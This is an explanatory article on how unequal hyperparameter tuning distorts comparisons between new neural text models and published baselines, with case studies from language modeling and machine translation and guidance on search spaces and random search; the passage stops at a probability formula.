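# Fair hyperparameter comparison with published baselines in neural text models

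## What a comparison of tuned text models measures

A neural text model is a computer program that sorts, translates or continues text by passing it through layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, often many millions of them, are the model's weights. During training, the program makes a prediction on an example, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers who propose a new model or training method support it by showing that it scores higher than an earlier method, the baseline. Both scores depend on choices people made before training. If they chose more carefully for one method than for the other, the comparison can show a gain that has little to do with the new idea.

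### Hyperparameters, trials and data splits

Hyperparameters are values chosen before training starts. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights. The dropout rate is the share of the network's internal signals that training switches off at random to discourage the network from memorizing the examples. Others include the number of layers and the number of examples used for each correction. Training may never settle if the learning rate is far too high, and may not finish in the available computing time if it is far too low. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 combinations of values for each of four training algorithms on nine tasks, and found that the learning rate was consistently one of the two hyperparameters that mattered most.

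A trial is one training run with one combination of hyperparameter values. Two trials with the same values can still produce different scores, because training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both.

To score trials, researchers divide their data into three sets. Training adjusts the weights on the training set. A model can do well there by memorizing, so researchers choose among trials by their scores on a validation set, which isn't used to adjust the weights. The winner of fifty trials probably had some luck on the validation set, so its score there is likely too high (the winner's curse). The published number should therefore come from a test set that wasn't used for training or choosing. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual practice as training many versions of each model,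 picking the best version of each by validation score, and comparing the picks on the test set.

Tuning means running trials to find good hyperparameter values. The oldest method is manual search, in which a person looks at the last result, changes something and runs the model again. Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so five learning rates and four dropout rates require 20 trials, and a third hyperparameter with three values raises the total to 60. Random sampling draws every value afresh from a range, so 20 trials test 20 different learning rates instead of five. Adaptive methods, such as Bayesian optimization, use the results so far to decide what to try next. Card and colleagues consider random sampling better than a grid for most problems. They say adaptive methods may find good values sooner but are generally harder to reproduce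 and to run in parallel. They consider manual search the least reproducible method, because different people make different decisions. Still, Mila's *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* cites a survey of authors at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 in which most tuned by hand or with rudimentary algorithms.

Even when tuning is automated, people still choose the search space, which is the set of hyperparameters to vary and the values to allow for each. They also set the tuning budget, which is the number of trials or hours of computing to spend. Both can differ unintentionally between the two sides of a comparison.

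### Where the baseline number comes from

The easiest way to get a baseline score is to copy it from the paper that introduced the baseline. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, warn that it is easy to miss details of the original training setup in such comparisons, so that the new result comes out better or worse for reasons unrelated to the methods. Matching those details usually means reproducing the earlier result in the same code, which they describe as extremely labor-intensive.

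Researchers who reproduce a baseline can run it with the hyperparameter values that its inventors published. Both methods then share the same code and data, but the inventors chose those values for their own data and model size, so the values may suit the new comparison badly. Researchers can fix this by retuning the baseline, which means searching for new values on the data and model used in the comparison. Retuning takes the most computing because every trial is a full training run.

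A fourth common practice is to give every method the same hyperparameter values. This is fair for some hyperparameters, but usually not for the learning rate. Nesterov momentum and Adam, for example, are both optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight corrections. Each has a hyperparameter called the "learning rate", but according to Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, the ranges that work well for them typically differ by several orders of magnitude. A value that suits Adam may leave a model that uses Nesterov momentum hardly trained. Models with different numbers of layers also need separately tuned learning rates for a fair comparison. Google accepts a shared value if earlier experiments indicate that the best value does not depend on what is being compared, or if the researchers are willing to limit their conclusion to that value.

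### A score belongs to a method and its tuning procedure

All four practices produce a number that goes into the table under the baseline's name, which is misleading because the name omits how the baseline was tuned. Dahl and colleagues point out that most training algorithms are templates that cannot be run until someone fills in the hyperparameters, either with specific values or with a procedure for finding them. They conclude that the tuning procedure, including its search space, is part of the method, so the same algorithm with two tuning procedures is in effect two methods.

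Their evidence comes from eight tasks, including translation. For each of four optimizers, they sampled 100 combinations of hyperparameter values and compared two ways of choosing among them. One picks the best combination for each task separately. The other picks a single combination for all tasks, the one whose largest shortfall from the separately tuned results is smallest. For AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, even that single combination was 19.5% worse than the separately tuned choice on at least one task. The smallest such shortfall among the four optimizers was 16.9%. Each combination was run only once, so luck accounts for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. A score reported for AdamW is therefore ambiguous unless the report also says how the hyperparameters were chosen.

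A comparison also depends on what each model was tuned for. In another experiment, Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW for 186,666 steps and again for 233,333, with the same best hyperparameters. Across 20 seeds, both versions ended with nearly the same error, between 22.4% and 23.0%, but the shorter run got there much sooner. An author who wants the lowest possible error has no reason to look for the shorter schedule. If a later paper copies that author's result and claims to reach the same error faster, it is comparing its speed with that of a baseline that wasn't tuned for speed.

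AlgoPerf, the benchmark behind both of these papers, ranks training algorithms by how quickly they bring models to a target score. On a 2026 leaderboard, an entry named after AdEMAMix came second of 13. AdEMAMix is an optimizer that adds a second, slower-moving average of past corrections to AdamW. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the entry's settings phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, while the tasks ran for roughly 8,000 to 113,000. The slow average was therefore barely active, and the entry was effectively well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

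### Splitting a reported gain

The difference between two published scores can be written as a sum of three parts:

$$\text{reported gain} = (N - B) + (b - n) + e$$

Here $N$ and $B$ are the scores that the new method and the baseline would reach on average after a thorough search. The terms $n$ and $b$ are how far each method falls below that score because of the settings it was run with. The term $e$ covers all effects of luck, such as a fortunate seed or a test set that happens to suit one model. Readers normally want to know $N - B$, but the table reports the whole sum.

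In an invented example, a baseline scores 80.0 with its authors' settings and 82.0 after a search, and the new method scores 82.5 after a search. A paper that runs the baseline without a search reports a gain of 2.5 points. If we ignore luck and assume both searches are thorough, $N - B$ is 0.5 and the baseline's shortfall $b$ is 2.0. Tuning the baseline alone would therefore have produced four fifths of the reported gain.

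Luck may account for the remaining 0.5-point gap. If a change of seed typically moves either score by 0.3 points (one standard deviation), the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $0.3 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42. A gap of 0.5 is only slightly larger, so one run of each method could not settle which is better. A longer search might also have raised the baseline's score above 82.0.

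Tuning affects real comparisons of text models in this way. Card and colleagues retuned four models that an earlier paper had compared on SciTail, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran a random search for each model and measured how many trials it took for the best validation score, on average, to match the published one. It took 2 trials for a simple baseline that counts overlapping words and 20 for the graph-based model that the earlier paper had proposed. With a large budget, every model improved substantially on its published score. The best model changed with the budget, although the neural models' scores stayed close together. The earlier paper did not report how it tuned the models, so Card and colleagues had to choose the search spaces themselves, and other choices would have changed these counts.

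The sign of the part of the difference that comes from tuning matters as much as its size, because unequal tuning is a problem only when it favors the winner. If the method with the larger budget wins, its lead may come from the method, the extra tuning, or both. When the winner had the smaller budget, tuning it more would not overturn the result.

With pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of general text before they learn a particular task, even $N - B$ mixes the effects of design, training text and computing power. XLNet, a 2019 model, learned from the same Wikipedia and book text as its predecessor BERT, plus three other collections. Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) argue in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* that one cannot completely separate these effects. XLNet's developers did also train versions of BERT's size on BERT's text, which removes much of the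 mixing when comparing those two models.

### Early statements of the problem

Statisticians had this worry before anyone applied it to neural text models. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that much of the apparent advance in classification methods might be illusory, partly because people get the best results from the methods they know best, and inventors know their own. He cited Robert Duin, who in 1996 had described how hard it is to compare methods that need expert handling with methods that run automatically, and Bradley Efron, who in 2001 had suggested that new methods always look better than older ones. On ten randomly selected datasets, Hand found that linear discriminant analysis, a technique from 1936, achieved at least 85% of the best published method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. That leaves little room for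 newer methods to improve, and tuning can easily produce a small improvement.

Jerome Friedman (2006) objected in *Comment* that an oversold method can still be important progress, though he too wanted more thorough validation of new procedures. Hand agreed in *Rejoinder* that there had been substantial advances, but still doubted that they were as great in practice as people often claimed.

The complaint became prominent in neural network research in 2018. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed the failure to identify where gains come from among four bad habits of the field. Their main example was a retuning study in which the LSTM, a text model design from 1997, outperformed newer designs meant to replace it. They suspected that peer review encourages the habit, because reviewers reward technical novelty and a careful hyperparameter search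 doesn't look novel. That same year, the workshop paper *Winner's Curse?*, by D. Sculley and colleagues, collected similar cases and asked for stronger standards of evidence, including a time-stamped record of results found during the research. Feurer and Hutter (2019), in a textbook chapter on automated tuning, wrote that a comparison is fair only if all methods receive the same level of tuning for the problem at hand.

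### Best at its best, or best with little tuning

The "same level" of tuning can be high or low, and the winner may depend on which. Hand expected an expert who carefully tunes every method and a novice who downloads standard software to rank the methods differently. Neither would be wrong. The expert wants to know which method performs best when tuned well, which takes a thorough search for every method. The novice wants to know which performs best with little tuning, so every method should get a small search budget or none.

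In the invented example, the new method won by 0.5 points after both searches. If it scores only 79.0 with its inventors' first-guess settings, while the baseline scores 80.0 with its authors' settings, then the baseline is better by one point for people who will not tune.

AlgoPerf separates the questions by running two contests. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of its first competition, describes the rules for each. One allows a limited hyperparameter search for each task, while the other requires the algorithm to do any tuning itself, within a longer time limit. Distributed Shampoo won the contest that allowed search, and a version of AdamW without a preset learning rate schedule won the other.

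Kasimbeg and colleagues later measured the effect directly with their 100 combinations per algorithm. For each of nine tasks, they divided the time allowed by the time the algorithm needed to reach the target, so a score of 2 on a task means it finished in half the time allowed. They then averaged the scores. For runs that missed the target, they projected the finishing time and gave a score of zero if it was more than twice the time allowed.

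| Training algorithm | Best combination for each task | One combination for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 |
| DiLoCo (single-worker) | 1.279 | 0.786 |

Muon is clearly ahead when each task gets its own settings, and slightly behind NAdamW when one combination has to serve for every task. The right-hand column overstates how well all four algorithms do, however, because the researchers picked each combination with hindsight, as the best of 100 on the same tasks shown in the table. DiLoCo is last in the middle column but leads when there is time for only five trials or fewer, because only 1% of its combinations failed badly, compared with 70% or more for each of the others. Only two of the nine tasks involve written text (language modeling and translation), so the ranking may well be different for text models alone.

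## Deciding whether to copy a score, reuse the authors' settings or retune

Copying a baseline score requires no new trials, while retuning can require hundreds, which is one reason papers differ in their approach. Another is that researchers disagree about whether to trust the people who invented a baseline or the people trying to beat it to choose its settings.

Copying scores from other papers became common in machine translation within a few years. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation systems. Few of the papers from before 2015 compared their own results with copied scores, but nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 did.

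### The case for copying and reuse

In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) write that researchers often carry hyperparameter values over from one experiment to the next because translation models take too long to train for a grid search to be practical.

Slow training can leave the new method untuned as well. The language models proposed in *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) trained too slowly for an extensive hyperparameter search. Most of them still came close to their baselines or beat them, using values not optimized for them. The unequal tuning favored the baselines, but the new models started from the baselines' trained weights, which may have helped them.

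Another reason to copy a score is that a table of published results is easier to use if each method keeps the same score from one paper to the next. If ten papers rerun a baseline, readers have ten scores for it and no simple way to choose between them. Sennrich and Zhang measured their systems with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the amount of wording a translation shares with a human one. Their best German–English system scored 33.60. Earlier papers on the same dataset had computed BLEU on lowercased text with the punctuation split off, so Sennrich and Zhang also scored their output that way and got 35.27, level with the best published result of 35.2. If they had put 33.60 into the published table, three earlier systems would have appeared to be better.

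Hand's point that inventors know their own methods best applies to the baseline too, and it also favors the original settings, since the baseline's inventors spent months finding out what makes it work. A rival hasn't done that, and has little incentive to search hard for settings that would shrink the reported gain. A careless search can produce a score below the published one, and readers may trust the lower score more because the rival reports retuning the baseline. The published score protects against this because it shows a level the baseline has already reached.

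### What can go wrong with a copied score

Two BLEU scores are comparable only if the researchers prepared the text in the same way before computing them. Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese–English translations from a 2020 translation contest and scored them several ways. The translations got 25.5 as submitted, 26.9 in lowercase, and 27.8 after the researchers standardized the punctuation and split the text aggressively into small units. The same test on a Chinese–English system gave scores from 36.6 to 39.5. They say researchers often treat a gap of about one point as real progress, but a mismatch in scoring can easily produce a gap of two.

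The training data may differ too. Many researchers drop long sentences before training to save time or memory, and few mention it. Marie and colleagues trained English–German systems with the same hyperparameters and varied only the length limit. With a limit of 120 word pieces, the system scored 30.9. A limit of 100 made almost no difference, but the score fell to 29.8 at 80 and 26.6 at 60. A new method trained with the longest limit could therefore beat a copied baseline trained with the shortest by 4.3 points, even if the method itself contributed nothing.

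Such mismatches are common. Marie and colleagues found that 38.5% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 claimed a method was superior based on comparing systems that had used different data. They left out doubtful cases, so the true share is probably higher.

A copied score also comes without the translations behind it, so a significance test is impossible. The usual test redraws the test sentences at random many times and checks how consistently one system stays ahead. To show why this matters, Marie and colleagues replaced a single sentence of the Japanese–English output with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the test found no significant difference because one sentence had caused the whole drop. Someone who saw only the two scores would have concluded that one system was far better.

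Their guideline is to avoid comparisons with copied scores. If a copied score is unavoidable, they would allow it only if both papers computed their scores in exactly the same way, with a tool that guarantees it. For translation, SacreBLEU does this by fixing the scoring steps and printing a signature that others can check. A matching signature shows that the scoring was consistent, but it doesn't show what training data each paper used or how thoroughly anyone tuned the baseline.

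### How retuning reversed a ranking of language models

Researchers who rerun the baseline in their own code avoid most of these mismatches, but they still have to choose its settings. The 2017 retuning study that Lipton and Steinhardt used as their main example showed how much results can depend on that choice.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compares three designs for language models, which predict the next word of a text. All three are recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. They differ in the cell, the arithmetic that updates the summary.

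- The LSTM (long short-term memory), from 1997, uses gates that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to let in.
- The recurrent highway network (RHN), from 2016, puts the summary through several processing steps for each word.
- The NAS cell, also from 2016, is named after neural architecture search. A program found it by testing thousands of candidate designs on Penn Treebank, a small and much-used collection of English text.

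The usual score for such models is perplexity. If the test text has $T$ words, and the model gave probability $p_t$ to the word that actually came in position $t$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, as if it were choosing at random among 60 equally likely words.

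The published scores for the three designs came from different code and different amounts of tuning. Melis and colleagues put all three into one program, gave each the same number of weights (either 10 million or 24 million), and tuned them with Google Vizier, a black-box tuner. This kind of tuner uses only the settings it has tried and their validation scores. It fits a statistical model to those results and proposes settings that are likely to improve on the best so far. Vizier tuned the learning rate, three kinds of dropout, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), and how the weights were divided between the vocabulary table and the cell. For LSTMs with several layers, it also tuned a fourth kind of dropout.

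The researchers ran the tuner until the scores seemed to have stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM with 24 million weights. They also considered a simple grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters, which makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. (The paper mistakenly gives $6^5$, or nearly 8,000.) They expected even this grid to come only within 3.0 perplexity points of the tuner's result.

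On Penn Treebank, the ranking turned around. The table shows test perplexities. The published LSTM is the best earlier one of similar size.

| Cell | Published (weights) | Retuned, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The RHN leads the LSTM by 3.6 points in the published results, but the LSTM leads by 3.9 after retuning. All three designs improved, but the LSTM gained 10.7 points and the RHN only 3.2. These differences are probably not due to luck, since Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was reliable on this data. Their LSTM also had some components that the published one lacked, so tuning doesn't explain all of its improvement, but the old design had clearly been undertuned. Merity and colleagues, who were working on LSTMs at the same time, reached 57.3 with 24 million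 weights.

The study's results on WikiText-2 are even more relevant to the choice between reuse and retuning. WikiText-2 is about twice the size of Penn Treebank and has a larger vocabulary. Earlier papers had produced their WikiText-2 results with settings tuned on Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues tested the LSTM both ways, with one layer each time:

| Model and where its settings were tuned | 10 million weights | 24 million weights |
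|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| RHN, WikiText-2 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| NAS, WikiText-2 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| LSTM, WikiText-2 | 69.1 | 65.9 |

If the NAS cell's inventors had tuned it on WikiText-2 and compared it with a 24-million-weight LSTM that used the Penn Treebank settings, they would have reported a win by 6.5 points. When both models are tuned on WikiText-2, the NAS cell loses by 3.9 points. Reusing the Penn Treebank settings made the LSTM 10.4 points worse, which was more than enough to move it from first place to last.

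A baseline that beats its published score can still be badly undertuned. The LSTM with reused settings scored 76.3, which was 11.4 points better than the 87.7 of the best earlier LSTM of similar size, so it would have looked like a strong baseline.

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had tuned it more thoroughly, which they called "nearly unavoidable during model development". People who build a model keep adjusting it until it works, and those adjustments amount to a search even if nobody counts the trials. The ranking also calls for caution because Melis and colleagues ran the RHN with five processing steps per word, while the published Penn Treebank version had ten, and tried the NAS cell with only one layer on both word-level datasets. The evidence that reused settings held the LSTM back is stronger,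 because it comes from comparing the LSTM with itself under different settings.

Their third dataset, Enwik8, shows the opposite danger. It is 100 million characters of Wikipedia, scored in bits per character, where lower is again better. With about 46 million weights, the retuned LSTM and RHN both scored 1.30, but the RHN's inventors had published 1.27 for a version of that size. Melis and colleagues attributed their weaker results to short training, because they had only enough computing power for about a tenth of the inventors' passes through the data. If a later paper had taken 1.30 as the RHN's score, a new model at 1.28 would have looked like an improvement. The published score was the fairer baseline here, even though so much computing had gone into the retuned one.

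### When settings carry over and when they don't

In machine translation, reused settings gave researchers a distorted view of neural systems. Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that neural translation needed more than 100 million words of translated text to overtake phrase-based translation, an older method that uses statistics to combine short translated phrases. Other researchers found similar weaknesses on small datasets. Many concluded that neural systems for languages with little translated text would need other data, such as untranslated text or data from related languages.

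Sennrich and Zhang noticed that the neural systems in these comparisons used settings typical of large datasets. They repeatedly halved a German–English dataset of transcribed talks, from 3.2 million English words to 100,000. On the smallest set, the phrase-based system scored 15.87 BLEU, while the neural system with settings close to those of Koehn and Knowles scored 0.00.

They then changed the neural system step by step. A newer network design with dropout and other standard improvements brought its score to 7.20. Cutting the vocabulary from about 14,000 word pieces to 2,000 raised the score to 12.10, since a model can't learn much about a word piece it sees only a few times. Smaller batches, with fewer words per weight update, added 0.3, and much heavier dropout brought the system level with the phrase-based system at 15.87. Adjusting the learning rate, the number of layers and one other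 value gave a final score of 16.57.

Some of this improvement came from the new design, but the later steps, which were nearly all hyperparameter changes, account for 9.4 of the 16.6 points. The final lead over the phrase-based system is small, at 0.7 points over three runs each. On the full dataset the lead is much larger, at 32.80 against 26.60. With the old settings, the neural system had lost there with 25.70. Unlike Koehn and Knowles, Sennrich and Zhang gave the phrase-based system no extra English text, so the two studies' crossover points are not strictly comparable.

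Even within this one dataset, the best settings depended on the amount of data. The last round of adjustments helped on 100,000 words but lowered the score on the full 3.2 million from 33.60 to 32.80, even though the language pair, kind of text and code were the same.

Reused settings can also work. Sennrich and Zhang applied the settings they had found on the smallest German–English set, unchanged, to a Korean–English dataset of about 90,000 sentence pairs. The neural system scored 10.37, up from 2.93 with its old settings, while the phrase-based system scored 6.57. Tuning on the Korean data might have raised the neural score further, but the reused settings were enough to show that the neural system could beat the phrase-based one.

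*Characterizing the hyper-parameter space of LSTM language models for mixed context applications* (2017) reports that the best language model of the time on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 used almost the same hyperparameter values for each, and takes this as a sign that the model was not very sensitive to them. The LSTM of Melis and colleagues, however, lost 10.4 points between the same two datasets. Whether settings carry over therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and is hard to know without running some trials. Even a record score with shared values doesn't prove that those values were the best for either dataset.

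### When the comparison is about language

Some researchers compare text models to learn about language. They train several kinds of model and test which ones learn a grammatical pattern, or which patterns a given kind learns easily. For instance, *Emergent Word Order Universals* (2024) uses language models to investigate why some word orders are more common than others across the world's languages. It reports that models with human-like constraints, such as limited memory, tend to have lower perplexity on the common orders.

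Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, replicated that study and two others while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some qualitative conclusions about what the models can do and even reversed the ranking of models. They warn that earlier findings, which researchers took for real tendencies of a type of model, may partly reflect how well the training happened to go. Tatsuki Kuribayashi, the first author of the word-order study, is also an author of the replication, so this isn't a case of a rival running a careless search.

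Retuning alone would not fully solve this problem. To show that one model translates better than another, researchers need only compare the two at their best settings, because those are the settings people would use. But a claim that LSTMs as a class prefer certain word orders should hold across all reasonable settings, including mediocre ones. Ning and colleagues therefore suggest that future papers report how performance varies across settings.

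A paper's list of hyperparameters may omit settings that matter. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) changed the order of the training data and tested models on different word orders. The models' apparent preferences changed, although the effects were subtle and somewhat inconsistent across languages and types of model. Someone who copies the learning rate and dropout but orders the data differently has therefore reused only some of the authors' settings.

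### A procedure for choosing

It helps to first list how the new comparison differs from the one in which the baseline's authors published their score. Copying a score has stricter requirements than reusing settings.

| Condition | To copy the score | To reuse the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Identical training, validation and test sets | Training data of similar size and kind |
| Preprocessing | Identical filtering, letter case and word splitting | No change that greatly affects vocabulary or sentence length |
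| Metric | Same scoring program and options | Authors tuned for the same goal, such as accuracy or speed |
| Model size | Baseline as large as the new model | Baseline as large as the one its authors tuned |
| Code | Same code, or a rerun that gives the same score | A rerun that gives the published score |
| Tuning effort | Reported, and similar to the new method's | Reported, and similar to the new method's |

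Copying a score is reasonable if all the conditions in the middle column hold, which is rare outside benchmarks that fix the data and the scoring for everyone. When a paper doesn't report its tuning effort, it is safest to assume that the baseline may be undertuned.

If any condition for copying fails, the next step, before any tuning, is to run the baseline on its original data with its authors' settings and check whether it reproduces the published score. A score well below the published one usually means there is a bug or an undocumented detail, and tuning could raise the score enough to hide the problem without fixing it. *Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling* (2020) is a useful example of this step. Its supplement describes the attempt to reproduce an earlier method, the neural cache, and lists the range and number of trials for the hyperparameters in the paper's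 own search. It also reports that some values went unsearched because of the computing budget.

If the rerun matches but the conditions for reusing the settings don't all hold, the researchers can search around the authors' settings on the new data. The authors' settings should be the first trial, so that the search can't end with a worse validation score than reusing them would have given. This answers much of the worry that rivals will tune a baseline carelessly.

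How far to search depends on how much has changed. Melis and colleagues searched around the best settings for their four-layer LSTM, limiting each hyperparameter to a window 15% to 25% as wide as its full range. The vast majority of the combinations they tried came within 3.0 perplexity points of the best, but results quickly worsened with wider windows. A small search near good settings is therefore fairly safe, though 3.0 points is close to the gap between the LSTM and the RHN on Penn Treebank. A small search may not reach far enough after a large change of data. In the translation experiments on 100,000 words, the final system used a vocabulary a seventh of its earlier size and a learning rate five times the original.

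It is also better to vary the important hyperparameters together than one at a time. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) tested 200 randomly chosen settings on WikiText-2 and found that the most influential hyperparameters were strongly coupled. The best value for one kind of dropout depended on the value of another, so tuning them one after the other can miss the best pair.

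The last step is to keep whichever settings score better on the validation set, the authors' or the new ones. If a published score for the same test set is directly comparable and still better than the rerun, as with the RHN's 1.27 on Enwik8, it also belongs in the table, and the new method has to beat it too.

In an invented example, a baseline's authors report an accuracy of 84.0, and repeated runs typically vary by about 0.3. A team reruns the baseline on the original data and gets 81.5, a gap too large to be chance. The team then finds that the authors had removed very long sentences from the training data. With the same filter, the rerun scores 83.8, which is within the usual variation. The team moves to its own dataset, where the authors' settings reach 76.0 on the validation set. The best of 20 further trials around those settings reaches 78.4, and the new method reaches 79.0 after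 a search of the same size. The new method is 0.6 points ahead of the retuned baseline, but would have appeared 3.0 points ahead if the team had reused the authors' settings. If none of the 20 trials had beaten 76.0, the team would have kept those settings, with some evidence that they suit the new data.

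## Choosing the search space for each method

A team that retunes a baseline must first choose a search space for it. If the baseline's best learning rate lies outside that space, the team won't find it no matter how many trials they run, and the new method will seem better than it is.

### Which hyperparameters to vary

*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) sorts hyperparameters into three groups by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect researchers want to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are those they must tune separately for each option to compare the options fairly. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout.

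Suppose a team wants to know whether dropout helps a text classifier. Whether to use dropout is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter in both versions, and the dropout rate is one only in the version with dropout. The team might fix the number of layers at four. It then runs two searches, one over the learning rate alone and one over the learning rate and dropout rate together, and compares the best trial from each. If it tuned the learning rate only with dropout on and reused that value with dropout off, it would be comparing dropout with an undertuned baseline.

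A hyperparameter's role can change from one experiment to another. For example, the activation function, which is the formula each unit of a network applies to its input, is a scientific hyperparameter if the team is testing which of two functions works better. It is a nuisance hyperparameter if the team is testing whether six layers work better than five and each network may use whichever function suits it. It is a fixed hyperparameter if the team uses one function throughout and limits its conclusion about layers to that function.

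With unlimited computing power, researchers would tune every nuisance hyperparameter. With a limited budget, each one they tune spreads the same trials over a larger space, which makes the search more likely to miss good settings for one of the methods. Google recommends fixing a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than tuning it. The caveat is serious if the hyperparameter interacts strongly with what the researchers are comparing. For example, the best weight decay typically depends on model size, so researchers wouldn't learn much from comparing a small and a large model at the same weight decay. Learning rates, momentum and other optimizer hyperparameters tend to interact most with other changes, so Google tunes them separately for each option by default.

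### Spacing and ranges

Learning rates work by multiplication. Going from 0.0001 to 0.0002 doubles every correction to the weights, while going from 0.0100 to 0.0101 hardly changes anything. If a team draws learning rates evenly between 0.00001 and 0.01, about 90% of its trials will use values above 0.001, and fewer than 1% will use values below 0.0001. The remedy is to draw the exponent evenly instead:

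$$\eta = 10^{u}, \quad u \text{ drawn evenly between } -5 \text{ and } -2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each tenfold step in the range now gets a third of the trials. On a grid, logarithmic spacing means multiplying each value by the same factor to get the next. With four values per tenfold step, the factor is $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.78. Dropout rates don't need a logarithmic scale, since their useful values usually lie within a fairly narrow range.

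Each method needs its own ranges, as the learning rates of Adam and Nesterov momentum showed. A narrow range can also stop a method from doing something it is capable of. Adam's correction to a weight is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of recent slopes of the error, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the correction is close to $(\eta/\epsilon)\,m$, which is what the older momentum method would do with a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. Adam can therefore imitate momentum, but only if the search space includes large values of $\epsilon$ and learning rates large enough to go with them. Many searches fix $\epsilon$ at a tiny default such as $10^{-8}$. In 2019, Choi, Shallue and colleagues showed in *On Empirical Comparisons of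 Optimizers for Deep Learning* that rankings of optimizers could change when researchers widened the search space. The models in that study are now old, but the algebra still applies.

A team can tell whether a range was wide enough only after searching it. If the best trial is near the edge, Google advises widening the range and searching again until the best trial is no longer near an edge. Plotting the validation score against each hyperparameter makes the problem easy to see. The team has to check each method, because a shared range can have the new method's best learning rate in the middle but exclude the baseline's.

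Widening the search range doesn't always help. If every trial above some learning rate fails and the best trials are just below it, training is probably unstable at higher rates, and the team has to fix the instability before it can use those rates. A large share of failed trials can also mean that the range is badly placed or the code has a bug.

The best trial can mislead even when its values fall in the middle of the search range. A very low learning rate hampers training, which can stop a model from memorizing its examples. If the search space has no dropout or weight decay, a low learning rate may give the best result for that reason alone, and a model prone to memorizing will look worse than it could with regularization. Google suggests checking whether validation error starts to rise late in training and, if so, adding or retuning something like dropout before drawing conclusions.

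### Grid search against random search

Using a grid to pick values from the chosen ranges wastes trials when some hyperparameters hardly matter. If dropout has no effect, a three-by-three grid of learning rates and dropout rates tests only three useful settings in nine trials, whereas nine random trials would each test a new learning rate.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared random search with grid search on small networks that classified images. An earlier study had tuned such networks on eight datasets with grids that averaged 100 trials. Bergstra and Bengio searched roughly the same space of seven hyperparameters at random, and eight trials were enough to match or beat the grids.

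To find out why, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the score from the hyperparameter values. Only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered much on any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied. For example, the number of units in the network mattered on one dataset, and the penalty on large weights mattered on another. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes $4^4 = 256$ trials, and someone with a new dataset wouldn't know which four to choose.

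They also tested a wider space that included several ways of preparing the images. Many of these were harmful, so random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, the wider search found better results than the narrow one. Whether a wide space helps or hurts a method can therefore depend on how many trials the method gets.

Random search is not always the best choice. Bergstra and Bengio compared it with an expert's mix of manual and grid search on a more complicated kind of network with 32 hyperparameters. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two. Grids are also reliable for one or two hyperparameters, so a plain list of learning rates is a good search if only the learning rate varies. All of these experiments used images, but the argument about wasted trials doesn't depend on the kind of data.

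Quasi-random search is slightly better than random search because it spreads the trials more evenly. When Bergstra and Bengio simulated a search for a hidden target that filled 1% of the space, the Sobol sequence, a quasi-random method, was consistently best by a few percentage points. Google prefers quasi-random search for finding good ranges and Bayesian optimization for the final search once the ranges are settled.

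### How likely random trials are to find good settings

The chance that random search succeeds is easy to calculate. Rank every combination in the search space by its score, and call the top 5% good. One random trial has a 0.05 chance of being good and a 0.95 chance of missing. The trials are independent, so the chance that all $n$ of them miss is $0.95^n$, and the chance that at least one is good is

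$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

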